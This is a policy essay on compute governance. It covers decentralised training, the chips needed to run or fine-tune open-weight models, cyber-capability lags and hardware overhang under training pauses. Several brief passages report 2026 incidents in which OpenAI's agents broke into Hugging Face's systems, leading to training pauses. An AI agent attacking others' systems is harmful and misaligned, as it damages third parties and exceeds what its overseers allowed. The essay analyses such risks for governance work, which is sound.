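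The record since then also suggests a slowdown. Covenant-72B used less than twice the compute of Consilience. If compute had kept growing 20-fold a year, somebody should have completed a run of several times 10^24 FLOP by the autumn of 2026, and apparently nobody has. One missing run is weak evidence about a trend, particularly with so few developers, but it makes an early catch-up less likely.

### What gaming cards can do

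Most of the largest training runs over the internet provide no evidence about gaming cards. Covenant-72B, for example, required each participant to have a server full of data-centre chips. Volunteers have trained small models on consumer hardware for years. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early project that took 22 days to finish a run that would have taken a standard server of the time over three months. Pluralis-8B is the best evidence that consumer hardware can train larger models.

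*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 contributors trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days, with help from a small number of the developer's own machines. The system did 63% as much training per unit of computing power as a central cluster of H100s would have, and the model's error on its training data stayed close to that of a comparison model trained in one place.

Three problems had made gaming cards unsuitable for a run like this:

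- **Memory.** A gaming card can't hold a whole large model while training it. Each contributor therefore held only one slice, and the data passed from slice to slice over the internet.
- **Connections.** Passing the data along creates far more traffic than occasional merging does, so the developers had to compress it about a hundredfold. Even then, delays on the connections and the speed of the cards limited progress.
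- **Reliability.** Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. The system had to route work around missing machines without stopping.

The design may suit larger models better than small ones. Doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between slices but quadruples the computation inside each slice, so the cards spend a smaller share of their time waiting. But a larger model also needs more slices, and each extra slice adds a delay. Avraham and colleagues argue this from theory and have not tested it beyond 8.6 billion parameters.

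The run worked, but it used little computing. About 19 H100s at 40% utilisation could have done the same training in the same 40 days. If the system scaled perfectly, a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP would need about 5,700 contributors like these, a run of GPT-4's size about 120,000, and one of Grok 4's size nearly 3 million. A popular project could attract 5,700 contributors. Even 120,000 is conceivable, since Folding@home had 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, but its contributors were helping to study diseases, which may attract more volunteers than training an AI model.

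All of these projects were cooperative, and most published their progress and invited people to join. A group planning something illegal could hardly recruit so openly. It could buy gaming cards instead, but it would then need to house, power and maintain thousands of slow machines to match a few hundred H100s. The millions of gaming cards in the world are therefore a poor guide to what a secret project could use.

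Letting strangers contribute to a training run creates problems that a closed project, such as a state using its own machines and staff, would avoid. Macrocosmos's first public attempt, in 2025, failed almost immediately because of technical overload and attacks by participants. Covenant-72B's system accepted results from only about 17 of the 24 participants active at a time, partly to keep out bad or copied work.

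Gaming cards may be more useful for modifying an existing model. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reports that a method for fine-tuning open-weight models over home-quality connections matched or exceeded training without compression, including on reasoning tasks. Fine-tuning takes little computation, so the small capacity of scattered cards matters less.

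### Whether this is a problem for regulators yet

Kryś and colleagues see several risks for compute governance. More actors could train capable models, and if a network had no central operator, a government would have nobody it could order to shut a model down. A developer could also split a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them saw its full size. They recommend better checks on customers and more information sharing between providers. They also stress that export controls remain useful, because low-communication training lets a developer spread chips across more places but doesn't reduce how many it needs.

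Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* gives a calmer view, based on interviews with the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. Only about a dozen companies own enough chips for frontier training, even when the chips at all their sites are counted together, so a government has few owners to watch. It can track their purchases, and cloud companies know who their large customers are. Building many data centres in secret would be expensive and difficult.

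The article predates the runs of 2026, but they do not contradict it. A frontier run still needs so many chips that the same few owners would hold them even if they were spread across many sites. The argument is weaker for a regime with a low fixed limit on training compute. Covenant-72B used nearly half of the 10^24 FLOP that MIRI's treaty would allow, with fewer than twenty participants at a time, none of whom needed to be a large technology company. Tracking chip purchases also misses chips delivered before the tracking began.

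Transformer acknowledges that reinforcement learning could make scattered chips more useful for training frontier models too. If developers use more of their compute to generate attempts at tasks, more of the work can happen on weakly connected chips. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told Transformer that researchers did not understand this kind of training well, and INTELLECT-2's disappointing result leaves the question open. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, MIRI researcher Rahman (2026) uses a model that suggests rules based on cluster size alone could fail against a well-funded developer, and recommends further safeguards.

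If efficiency triples every year, a training run the size of Covenant-72B's could, three years from now, achieve what takes about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP today, even if no network grows. Regulators who monitor only large data centres would have to accept whatever a model of that strength can do.

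## Measurements of running models: how few chips a finished model needs

Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but that an actor who already has the finished model can run it on a single cluster of a few chips.

The gap between training and running compute widens as models grow. A reader pointed out in a comment on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, that a model three times larger takes nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run. Training compute grows with both the size of the model and the amount of training data, and developers usually give larger models more data.

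### What fits in memory

The chips running a model have to hold all its parameters in memory. The memory needed is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one occupies.

DeepSeek says that V4-Pro, its open-weight model from April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists the model's format as a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, which take half a byte and one byte each. The parameters therefore take up between 0.8 and 1.6 terabytes (TB), probably near the low end because most of the model is in 4-bit. Counting the model as 1 TB leaves some margin. An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so thirteen of them can hold the model.

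The table repeats the calculation for two other open-weight models and for Nvidia's newer chips, the GB200 with about 186 GB of memory and the GB300 with about 288 GB.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for parameters | H100s | GB200s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 0.5 TB | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | about 1 TB | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | at least 1.4 TB | 18 | 8 | 5 |

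These are minimums, since the chips also need memory for the text they are processing. The model itself may also need more memory on older chips. If they store every parameter of DeepSeek V4-Pro in 8 bits, the model takes 1.6 TB, the memory of twenty H100s.

Training took far more hardware than running the model does. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which seems to share Kimi K2.6's design, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At 40% utilisation, that is about 1,900 H100s running for 90 days, while one ordinary server with eight H100s can hold the finished model.

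MIRI's treaty would leave at most 16 H100s unmonitored. Together they have 1.28 TB of memory, which is enough for DeepSeek V4-Pro in its compact format but not for Kimi K3, based on the parameter count in its model card, *Kimi K3*. Six GB300s can hold Kimi K3, but they count as only about 15 H100 equivalents (H100e) because the unit doesn't account for memory. A limit meant to stop people running large models would have to be based at least partly on memory.

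### One user or thousands

A model that fits on a cluster may still run too slowly, or serve too few users, to be of much use. To produce each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. One read can serve many requests at once, so a cluster with a single user leaves most of its capacity unused. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates, with a simplified calculation, that the total output of a rack of 72 GB200s running Kimi K2.6 rises with the number of simultaneous users up to about 870.

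Each request also takes up memory, because the chips store intermediate results for all the text the model has read so far. For Kimi K2.6, these results take up about 280 MB for a request of 8,000 tokens, which implies about 4.5 GB for one of 128,000 tokens. A server with eight H100s has 140 GB left after loading the model, enough for about 500 of the short requests or 31 of the long ones. Long requests matter more here because an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) builds up a long record.

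A benchmark from Artificial Analysis replays recorded work by coding agents to measure how many agents a system can run at once while meeting speed targets. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives the result as 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200. At those rates, sixteen H200s would support about 22 agents and a rack of 72 GB300s about 4,100. The H200 does worse because it can serve DeepSeek V4 to a few users but lacks the memory to serve many, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*.

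The speed targets reflect what paying customers will accept. A secret project could run its agents more slowly, which might let it fit more of them on the same chips. It would still have dozens of agents, not thousands, on a small cluster of old chips.

### How much the world's chips could run

Epoch AI's exercise also gives a rough total, assuming that every GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025 runs Kimi K2.6 in racks of 72 and that each user receives at least 35 tokens per second. These 3.4 million chips have about 40% of the world's computing capacity. For each step, the researchers calculate how long the arithmetic and the data movement would each take, and count only the longer time.

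This first calculation was too optimistic, so it was corrected using 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. With that correction, output ranges from 20 billion tokens per second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input to 500 million for requests with 128,000. At 35 tokens per second per user, that is enough for about 570 million simultaneous users in the first case and 14 million in the second.

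The lower figure works out to roughly 300 users per rack, far below the 4,100 agents in the Artificial Analysis benchmark. The workloads differ because Epoch AI treats each request as new, so the chips process all 128,000 input tokens from the start, whereas a working agent can usually reuse what the chips have already stored. The test runs also used much smaller systems than a full rack. The estimate is therefore accurate only to within about an order of magnitude, and it applies only to models like Kimi K2.6, since nobody outside the leading companies knows how large their models are.

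Even 300 agents may be a lot for one group. At a little under $50,000 per chip, a rack costs about $3.5 million, a third of what 300 H100s would cost.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compared all the chips sold by mid-2025 with all those sold by mid-2026 and found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, against 2.6-fold for arithmetic. According to a Russian press report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the measure is an estimate of how many requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens already stored and adds about 1,000 new ones. The 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 covers uncertainty about chip sales but not about whether the workload is typical. When the researchers checked the model against a real system running Kimi K3, a GB300 produced about half the predicted output.

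Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, supplied 73% of the agent capacity but 50% of the arithmetic. A GB300 can run eight times as many agents as an H200 in this model, and 41 times as many in the Artificial Analysis benchmark. The two estimates differ widely, but both suggest that H100e understates how much a missing Blackwell chip matters to someone who wants to run agents.

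If capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, 78% of what existed in mid-2026 came from chips sold in the previous twelve months. Stopping sales would therefore do much to limit inference on a massive scale. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that chips produced over about two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models. Growth should slow even without a ban, because the move to Blackwell was an unusually large step and Epoch AI expects the next generation to improve on the GB300 only about 2.2-fold. But a ban would not affect an existing cluster of thirteen H100s.

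### Waiting for somebody else to train the model

Having enough chip memory to run a model only helps an actor who can get the model's parameters. Open-weight developers publish theirs, so an actor can wait for one of them to catch up with the frontier instead of training a model.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score the previous November. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the lag had grown slightly since October 2025.

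*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports tests of cyberattack ability on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks that a model has to break into unaided. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for models from most of 2025.

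Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. The private figure is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work, so four months looks like the low end of the range.

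Even ten months is short compared with the 1.5 to 5.7 years that a group with sixteen H100s would have to wait before training its own equivalent of a 10^26 FLOP model. The group can get such a model sooner by downloading one, and it doesn't need anyone who knows how to train models. This approach depends on a few companies, most of them Chinese, continuing to publish their best work. A treaty could stop new releases, but people would still have the models they had already downloaded.

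Someone who steals a closed model's parameters would have the same model the developer had that day, without waiting even a few months.

### Fine-tuning a downloaded model

Fine-tuning lies between training a model and merely running one, and the compute it takes varies enormously with the amount of extra training.

Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. At six FLOP per parameter per token, fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, which sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would finish in about eight hours. In 2024, Heim and Koessler considered it typical for extra training to take 1% of the compute that went into the original model, and the most they found for a large model was 14%. On the same sixteen chips, extra training would take three and a half months at 1% of the compute that went into Kimi K2.5, and four years at 14%. Reinforcement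 learning would be slower still.

Memory may be the tighter limit. Ordinary fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes per parameter because it stores several extra numbers for each one, so a model with a trillion parameters would need 16 TB, the memory of 200 H100s. Methods that leave the original parameters fixed and train a small added set avoid most of the extra memory, though they may change the model less. Light modification is therefore possible on a cluster not much larger than the one that runs the model, but adding substantial new abilities may take hundreds of chips.

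### After a dangerous model exists

Because of this asymmetry, Barnett argues that governments should prevent a catastrophically dangerous model from ever existing. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, do much of the research needed to build a model that could, or be modified to do either.

Until such a model exists, governments only have to control training, and everyone can keep using current models. Once a developer has trained one, deleting it is not enough, because nobody can prove to other governments that every copy is gone. Training normally leaves copies on many chips and in many saved checkpoints, so the developer could easily keep one. Barnett therefore thinks governments would at least have to monitor what the developer runs. If the model leaked or the developer published it, governments would have to find and monitor every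 cluster able to run it, including quite small ones, which he considers prohibitively difficult.

The same stock of chips matters much more once a model is finished. If inspectors had located all but 1% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, the missing 200,000 H100e could complete one training run of Grok 4's size in 90 days, provided they were all H100s and somebody could connect them. They could instead form 12,500 clusters of sixteen, each able to hold a 1 TB model. Most owners of such clusters would not want to misuse them, but inspectors would have to find nearly every cluster to be confident that nobody was running the model.

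The number of suitable machines would also grow over time. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. If that holds for the dangerous ability, the suitable machines would come to include gaming cards, and no regulator has a list of them.

Barnett also warns that models that can do AI research could find more efficient training methods just by running, without a large training run that inspectors might notice. But he concedes that if a model becomes dangerous only when it runs for very long or in very many copies, running it that way may be feasible only on large clusters that governments already monitor. Sixteen H200s running about 22 agents would probably make slow progress, particularly since many research ideas also need chips for experiments.

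### Whether a small cluster can do serious harm

Current open-weight models may not be dangerous enough for any of this to apply yet. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open-weight model when it came out. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack, it stalled at around step 11, even though the network had no active defenders. But AISI made little effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so their true ability may be somewhat higher.

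This reassurance is temporary. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, they would match those two between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its results do not show whether open-weight developers can repeat jumps that large.

Another objection is that serious harm may take more inference than a small cluster can supply. For cyberattacks, inference costs so far look low. An attempt at AISI's simulated attack used up to 100 million tokens, which would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at their developers' prices. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, $1,000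 would rent sixteen H100s for about one to two days.

The objection is much stronger for harms that need physical means. A model that helps design a pathogen does not supply a laboratory, materials or laboratory skills, and a group without them gains little from more chips. Controls on those things may be more useful than searching for small clusters. The objection is also strong for any plan that needs thousands of agents working for months, because that would take racks of recent chips and the power to run them.

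Defenders also have far more capacity than any hidden cluster. Large American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and they can use stronger closed models months before an attacker has an open equivalent. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

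Most of the defenders' chips are also busy with other work. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold. Companies would have to take chips away from customers to use them for defence.

The Firefox test suggests that extra capacity would not always help defenders. The browser's developers had already found the flaws and published security fixes, but had not yet delivered them to users. GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to identify where to attack.

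## Historical comparisons and forecasting models: hardware overhang and the timing of limits

The calculations so far cover what somebody could do with today's stock of chips. But the relevant stock could be much larger, because governments would need time to agree on limits, and those limits might later lapse or collapse. Some opponents of pausing AI development argue that a pause would therefore backfire by building up a hardware overhang that developers could use all at once when the pause ended.

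### Where the idea comes from

The earliest versions of the argument were about the difficulty of developing AI software, rather than pauses. Some writers expected human-level AI to follow within a few decades of sufficiently cheap computers. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) describes a talk in which he and Carl Shulman considered what would happen if software were the obstacle instead. They argued that a "singularity", a period of runaway AI progress, would probably be slower and more predictable if it came early than if it came late, because the longer people take to find the right program, the more cheap hardware there is to run it on.

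The 2011 blog post *Future technology merger or trainwreck* already uses the term "hardware overhang". It quotes the prediction that the first AI would probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed, with an internet of other machines to take over. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described the same idea in 2012 as "computing overhang". LessWrong's glossary entry *Computing overhang* still defines the term by a change in software, in which new algorithms suddenly exploit existing computers far better than the old ones did.

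Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a wider audience. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought faster hardware progress would mean a larger overhang, and so a faster rise from human-level AI to superintelligence. People would have less time to respond, and it would be harder to limit how much hardware an AI could access. Small projects, which he expected to care less about safety, would also have a better chance of success. He concluded that more hardware was probably bad on balance.

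In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one reader of the book objected that the overhang had probably been used up already, because if hardware is cheap and useful, developers will have bought plenty of it long before their systems reach human level. Another replied that the right algorithm might not work at all until it was complete, so extra hardware would have been useless before then. But he admitted that somebody would then have to explain why the algorithm should start working so suddenly. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* similarly objects that an AI's ability to learn quickly from existing data matters only after somebody has worked out how to build the AI.

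The sceptics were largely right about how the field would develop. Developers have added hardware and improved their methods at the same time, and nobody has yet produced a human-level system that needs only a fraction of the available machines. But the largest known training run used only about 1% of the world's stock of AI chips. A ban on new chips would also leave the older kind of overhang in place, because somebody could still find a much better way to use existing chips.

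### The argument against a pause

The version in current policy debates replaces the missing algorithm with a rule:

1. Governments forbid large training runs but let companies keep buying chips.
2. Chips accumulate and become faster, and researchers keep finding better methods.
3. The pause ends and the limits come off completely.
4. Developers train on the hardware they could not use before, and capability jumps to the level it would have reached without a pause, or close to it.

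Some people conclude that a pause is less useful than it looks, because a three-year pause in training delays dangerous AI by less than three years. Others conclude that a pause is worse than doing nothing, a claim that needs quite different evidence.

Suppose a dangerous system would arrive in five years without a pause, but governments stop training one year from now, for three years. If progress then resumes at its old speed, the system arrives eight years from now, three years later than without the pause. If developers progress steadily and catch up with the old trend in two years, it arrives about five and a half years from now. If they catch up in one year, it arrives five years from now, and the pause causes no delay.

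In this example, the pause never makes the danger arrive sooner. An opponent who claims that the pause does harm has to argue that how the time is distributed matters. In the one-year case, developers make four years' worth of progress in a single year, so researchers have much less time to study models that are nearly dangerous, and society has less time to adapt to each new capability. This is a real loss if most useful safety work needs nearly dangerous models. But the pause might still be worthwhile if governments could use the three quiet years to write laws and build an inspection system, or if researchers could make progress with weaker models.

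The harm also depends on how quickly developers can use up the overhang. Defenders of a pause point out that people who worry about an overhang usually expect the last stretch before superintelligence to be short anyway, perhaps a couple of years. A pause then loses valuable time only if developers catch up within months, or a year at most. That seems hard, because they would have to run experiments, complete several large training runs in sequence, and correct their mistakes. If the danger would otherwise have arrived during the pause, the pause delays it regardless of what happens later.

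A separate objection is that a limit on large training runs might push researchers towards other kinds of AI that are harder to understand or control. If so, the limit could be harmful even without an overhang, but this depends on what researchers would turn to, which is hard to predict from the historical and hardware evidence.

### Three years with and without new chips

The size of the overhang depends on whether the pause also stops chip production. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 13 million of them bought that year. The table shows the stock after a three-year pause in training, ignoring chips that fail.

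| Chip production during the pause | Stock after three years (H100e) | Increase | Share needed to return to the training trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | about 310 million | 16-fold | 6% |
| Sales stay at 13 million a year | about 60 million | 3-fold | one third |
| Production stops | 20 million | none | all of it |

The last column is based on the growth in compute used for frontier training runs, which has been about fivefold a year. After three years at that rate, a frontier run would use 125 times as much compute as Grok 4's. That would require 20 million H100s running for 90 days, under the earlier assumptions of 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation.

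If chip production continues as before, a large company could return to the trend almost immediately. Google, which owns about a quarter of the world's capacity, would need only a quarter of its chips. If sales stay flat, no single company would have enough chips to do this with a 90-day run. If production stops, a 90-day run that matched the trend would take every AI chip in the world.

A developer willing to train for longer could do better than the last column suggests. Spread over a full year, the same run would need about 5 million H100s. Even with no new production, the United States would have that many if it took over the data centres on its soil, while China would not. So a halt to production makes it very difficult for anyone except one or two governments to return suddenly to the trend.

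It doesn't remove the existing overhang, since even the largest known run used only a small part of the stock. Better methods would also keep increasing what the installed chips can do, though probably more slowly while large runs were forbidden.

These scenarios also matter for cheating during the pause. A hidden 1% of the stock would be 200,000 H100e if production stops at the start, but about 3.1 million after three years of normal growth. A regime that limits training but not chip sales therefore makes cheating more rewarding every year, even if inspectors find the same share of the chips.

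### Other technologies

If pauses usually lead to a rapid catch-up, other technologies ought to provide examples. In December 2023, a researcher at AI Impacts published a systematic search for them. The study used two collections of data about technological progress, one with 135 entries and one with 21 case studies, which together contained several hundred graphs.

The researcher first looked for cases with a steady trend, a gap, and then a rapid return to the trend, and next looked for the cause of each gap. A case counted as overhang only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had stopped progress and better inputs explained the recovery. The study also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

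The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and, apart from a small improvement in 1947, did not resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Two years of extremely rapid progress followed the 1963 record, but the record did not quite return to its pre-war trend, and progress soon stopped again. Record-breaking cars also cost at most tens of millions of dollars, and somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner if more had been at stake.

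The graph for optical cables looks much more like an overhang, with a gap and a complete recovery, but a technical problem caused the gap. Engineers had to make three changes at once before the next generation of cables would work, and those changes brought a large improvement. Particle accelerators have a similar history of new designs taking over as old ones reached their limits, so neither case shows what happens when a government lifts a ban.

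American Prohibition was a real ban that ended, but the study found no usable data on what alcohol cost to produce before and after it. People drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in production costs.

The study's answer was that technologies do not typically develop an overhang when something outside them interrupts progress. It suggested several reasons:

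- Governments seldom lift restrictions completely. In 1974 American scientists agreed to suspend experiments with recombinant DNA, and when they resumed, strict guidelines replaced the moratorium.
- Investors and skilled people leave a field that might face further bans, and the people are slow to return.
- Suppliers develop their products more slowly when they lose a major customer.

The researcher also compared AI with nuclear power. Reactors were becoming cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules helped reverse the trend. Advocates think looser rules could cut construction costs about tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. None expects the millionfold drop that would return the industry to its old trend line.

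This is useful evidence against treating a full catch-up as the normal outcome, but it cannot rule one out for AI. Governments rarely ban an important technology and then allow it again, and the study does not report how many of its graphs contain a gap with an outside cause. If only a few do, one partial catch-up among them is not very reassuring.

AI may also differ from most of these technologies in what limits its progress. A reader of the AI Impacts study commented that many technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause. AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper. The land speed record fits this explanation quite well. Jet engines improved throughout the gap because aircraft makers wanted them, and record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market. AI developers, by contrast, are among the largest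 buyers of the chips they depend on, so stopping their work could slow how quickly chips improve.

### The dispute over interwar navies

Another critic of the study proposed warships as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the building of battleships until 1936. According to one dataset, the US Navy's total tonnage rose from just under 2 million in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945, a nearly sixfold increase. The critic thought aircraft carriers were a better measure because they decided the Pacific war. The United States began the war with seven full-size carriers and one escort carrier. Counting an escort carrier as 30% of a full-size one, the critic calculated that the carrier fleet grew more than eightfold. Aircraft had also improved greatly while the treaty held back shipbuilding, much as chips might improve during a pause in training.

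The AI Impacts researcher looked into the example and consulted a specialist in naval history. The tonnage data seemed to show a catch-up for the United States and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers. The specialist convinced the researcher that the data were unreliable, since they mixed warships with support vessels and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. He also argued that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and that without either the treaty or the war, it would not have had more than thirty large carriers in 1945.

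The specialist's explanation seems more convincing, because the size of a navy depends heavily on how much a government is willing to spend. It is only partly reassuring about AI, because a treaty might well end because of a war or severe crisis, which would give the governments involved a strong reason to use every available chip. The crisis would cause the surge in effort, but the number of chips would limit its size. Shipyards needed years to build a fleet, whereas a government with working data centres could begin training almost at once.

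### Whether companies would keep buying chips

If training stopped, the companies that train models might buy fewer chips. In an online debate about overhang, one defender of pausing argued that demand would fall for nearly everything AI progress depends on. Investors would put less money into chip design, factories and research, and fewer people would enter the field. The defender argued that a sharp jump after the pause would be plausible if the pause held back only one input, but that a serious pause would slow them all.

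Several people replied that this expects too much of any pause governments are likely to agree on. A realistic pause would probably cover only the largest training runs, so research on smaller models would continue and companies would still want chips to run their existing models. One participant thought such a limited pause would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place. He added that it might even attract investment, because new companies could catch up with the leaders' current knowledge and be ready to compete when the limits ended. Another pointed out that existing commitments would sustain spending on chip development for several years.

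One critic of pausing calculated that a three-year pause would make the first training run afterwards effectively about 32,000 times larger. He assumed three generations of hardware, each four times as good as the last, which gives a factor of 64. He allowed another factor of 64 for better methods, and a factor of 8 because companies' spending on their largest runs would double every year.

Most of these assumptions are too generous. Nvidia has taken about two years, rather than one, to release each new generation of graphics cards. With the 1.35-fold annual improvement in chips that Dean assumed in 2025, and a threefold annual gain from better methods, the jump is about 530-fold, which is still very large. It also depends on companies continuing to double the budget for something they were not allowed to do.

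The market has changed since that debate in a way that affects both sides. Newman (2026), in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, describes the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a broader overhang. When chatbots created the demand, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch more of their production to AI chips. Vast amounts of text already existed in digital form, and people already did most office work on computers.

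Newman writes that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. This is probably a large overestimate, because he also writes that capacity doubles every seven months, which would give less than a 200-fold increase by May 2026. Even so, capacity grew extremely fast because the factories already existed.

By the spring of 2026 the overhang had turned into a shortage because AI agents had raised demand faster than suppliers could add chips. Newman reports that providers tightened usage limits and that rents for H100s began to rise steeply after years of decline, even though the chip was four years old. Several leading developers told Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, that they worried they had bought too little computing power. A few months earlier, people had been talking about a bubble and overspending.

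The overhang consists mostly of chips already in use, which their owners can usually switch from serving customers to training if they accept the lost revenue. The shortage is evidence against the simplest picture of an overhang, in which many chips sit idle.

The shortage also weakens the claim that demand would collapse during a pause. By 2026 customers wanted more computing power than anyone could supply, and that demand would not disappear if the models stopped improving. In 2023, by contrast, it was reasonable to think that developers bought chips largely in the hope of training better models. Bogaart and colleagues report that the large cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects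 its data-centre capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 10 in 2027.

Some of this spending assumes that better models are coming, so a long pause would reduce it. Companies selling models of similar quality might also have to cut prices. But a halt limited to training would probably leave chip sales flat or growing, at least for the first few years. The stock would then be 60 to 310 million H100e at the end of the three-year example.

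Other limits on production might keep the result towards the lower end. Newman cites a forecast that AI will use most of the world's memory-chip production in 2026 and 69% of it in 2027. By 2030 AI could be using most of the advanced chip-making capacity of every kind, leaving little to convert, so growth would depend on building new factories. The stock would then grow more slowly, in percentage terms, during a pause that began around 2030 than during one that began now, although it would be far larger at the start.

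### The training pauses of 2026

Developers paused some of their training in 2026, but only briefly. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its largest planned training run was on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after another incident.

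Chip deliveries continued during all of these pauses. In the third quarter of the year, which covers most of this period, Broadcom shipped TPUs with a capacity of about 2 million H100e. If the world buys about 33 million H100e in 2026, two weeks of sales come to 1.3 million, or roughly 3% of the stock at the time. An overhang of that size would be too small to notice, and most companies kept training throughout. The episode shows that chip deliveries can continue while a developer stops training, but it cannot show whether a jump would follow a pause of several years.

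### Stopping growth in 2027 or in 2029

A different kind of limit would let developers keep training but give them no more computing power. In a 2026 online thread about the proposed ban on new data centres, someone who helped build the AI Futures Model used it to estimate the effect of such a limit. The model forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones and comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The calculation used settings attributed to "Daniel", presumably Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, and held the computing power for experiments and training at its level on a chosen date.

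| When computing power stops growing | Automated coder | From automated coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |

An automated coder is an AI that can do all the programming work of a leading AI company. A freeze at the start of 2027 delays its arrival by about nine years, while a freeze at the start of 2029 delays it by about one year.

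Developers' computing power for experiments is growing about threefold a year, and the model's builders expect this to slow to twofold by 2030. The developers' human workforce is doubling every year, which the builders expect to slow to 1.5-fold. From interviews and surveys, they estimate that ten times as much computing power for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive, while a hundred times as many programmers would make it only two or three times as productive.

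Together, these figures imply that about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from computing power, so a freeze leaves about 30% of that growth. Progress in methods slows gradually, because researchers keep the computing power they had on the day of the freeze but miss more each year of the experiments that further growth would have allowed. Averaged over the first twelve years, methods improve at about half their normal speed. Training runs also stop getting larger. If larger runs normally account for about half of all progress, the overall speed falls to roughly a quarter of normal. This matches the model's result, in which about three years of progress take twelve.

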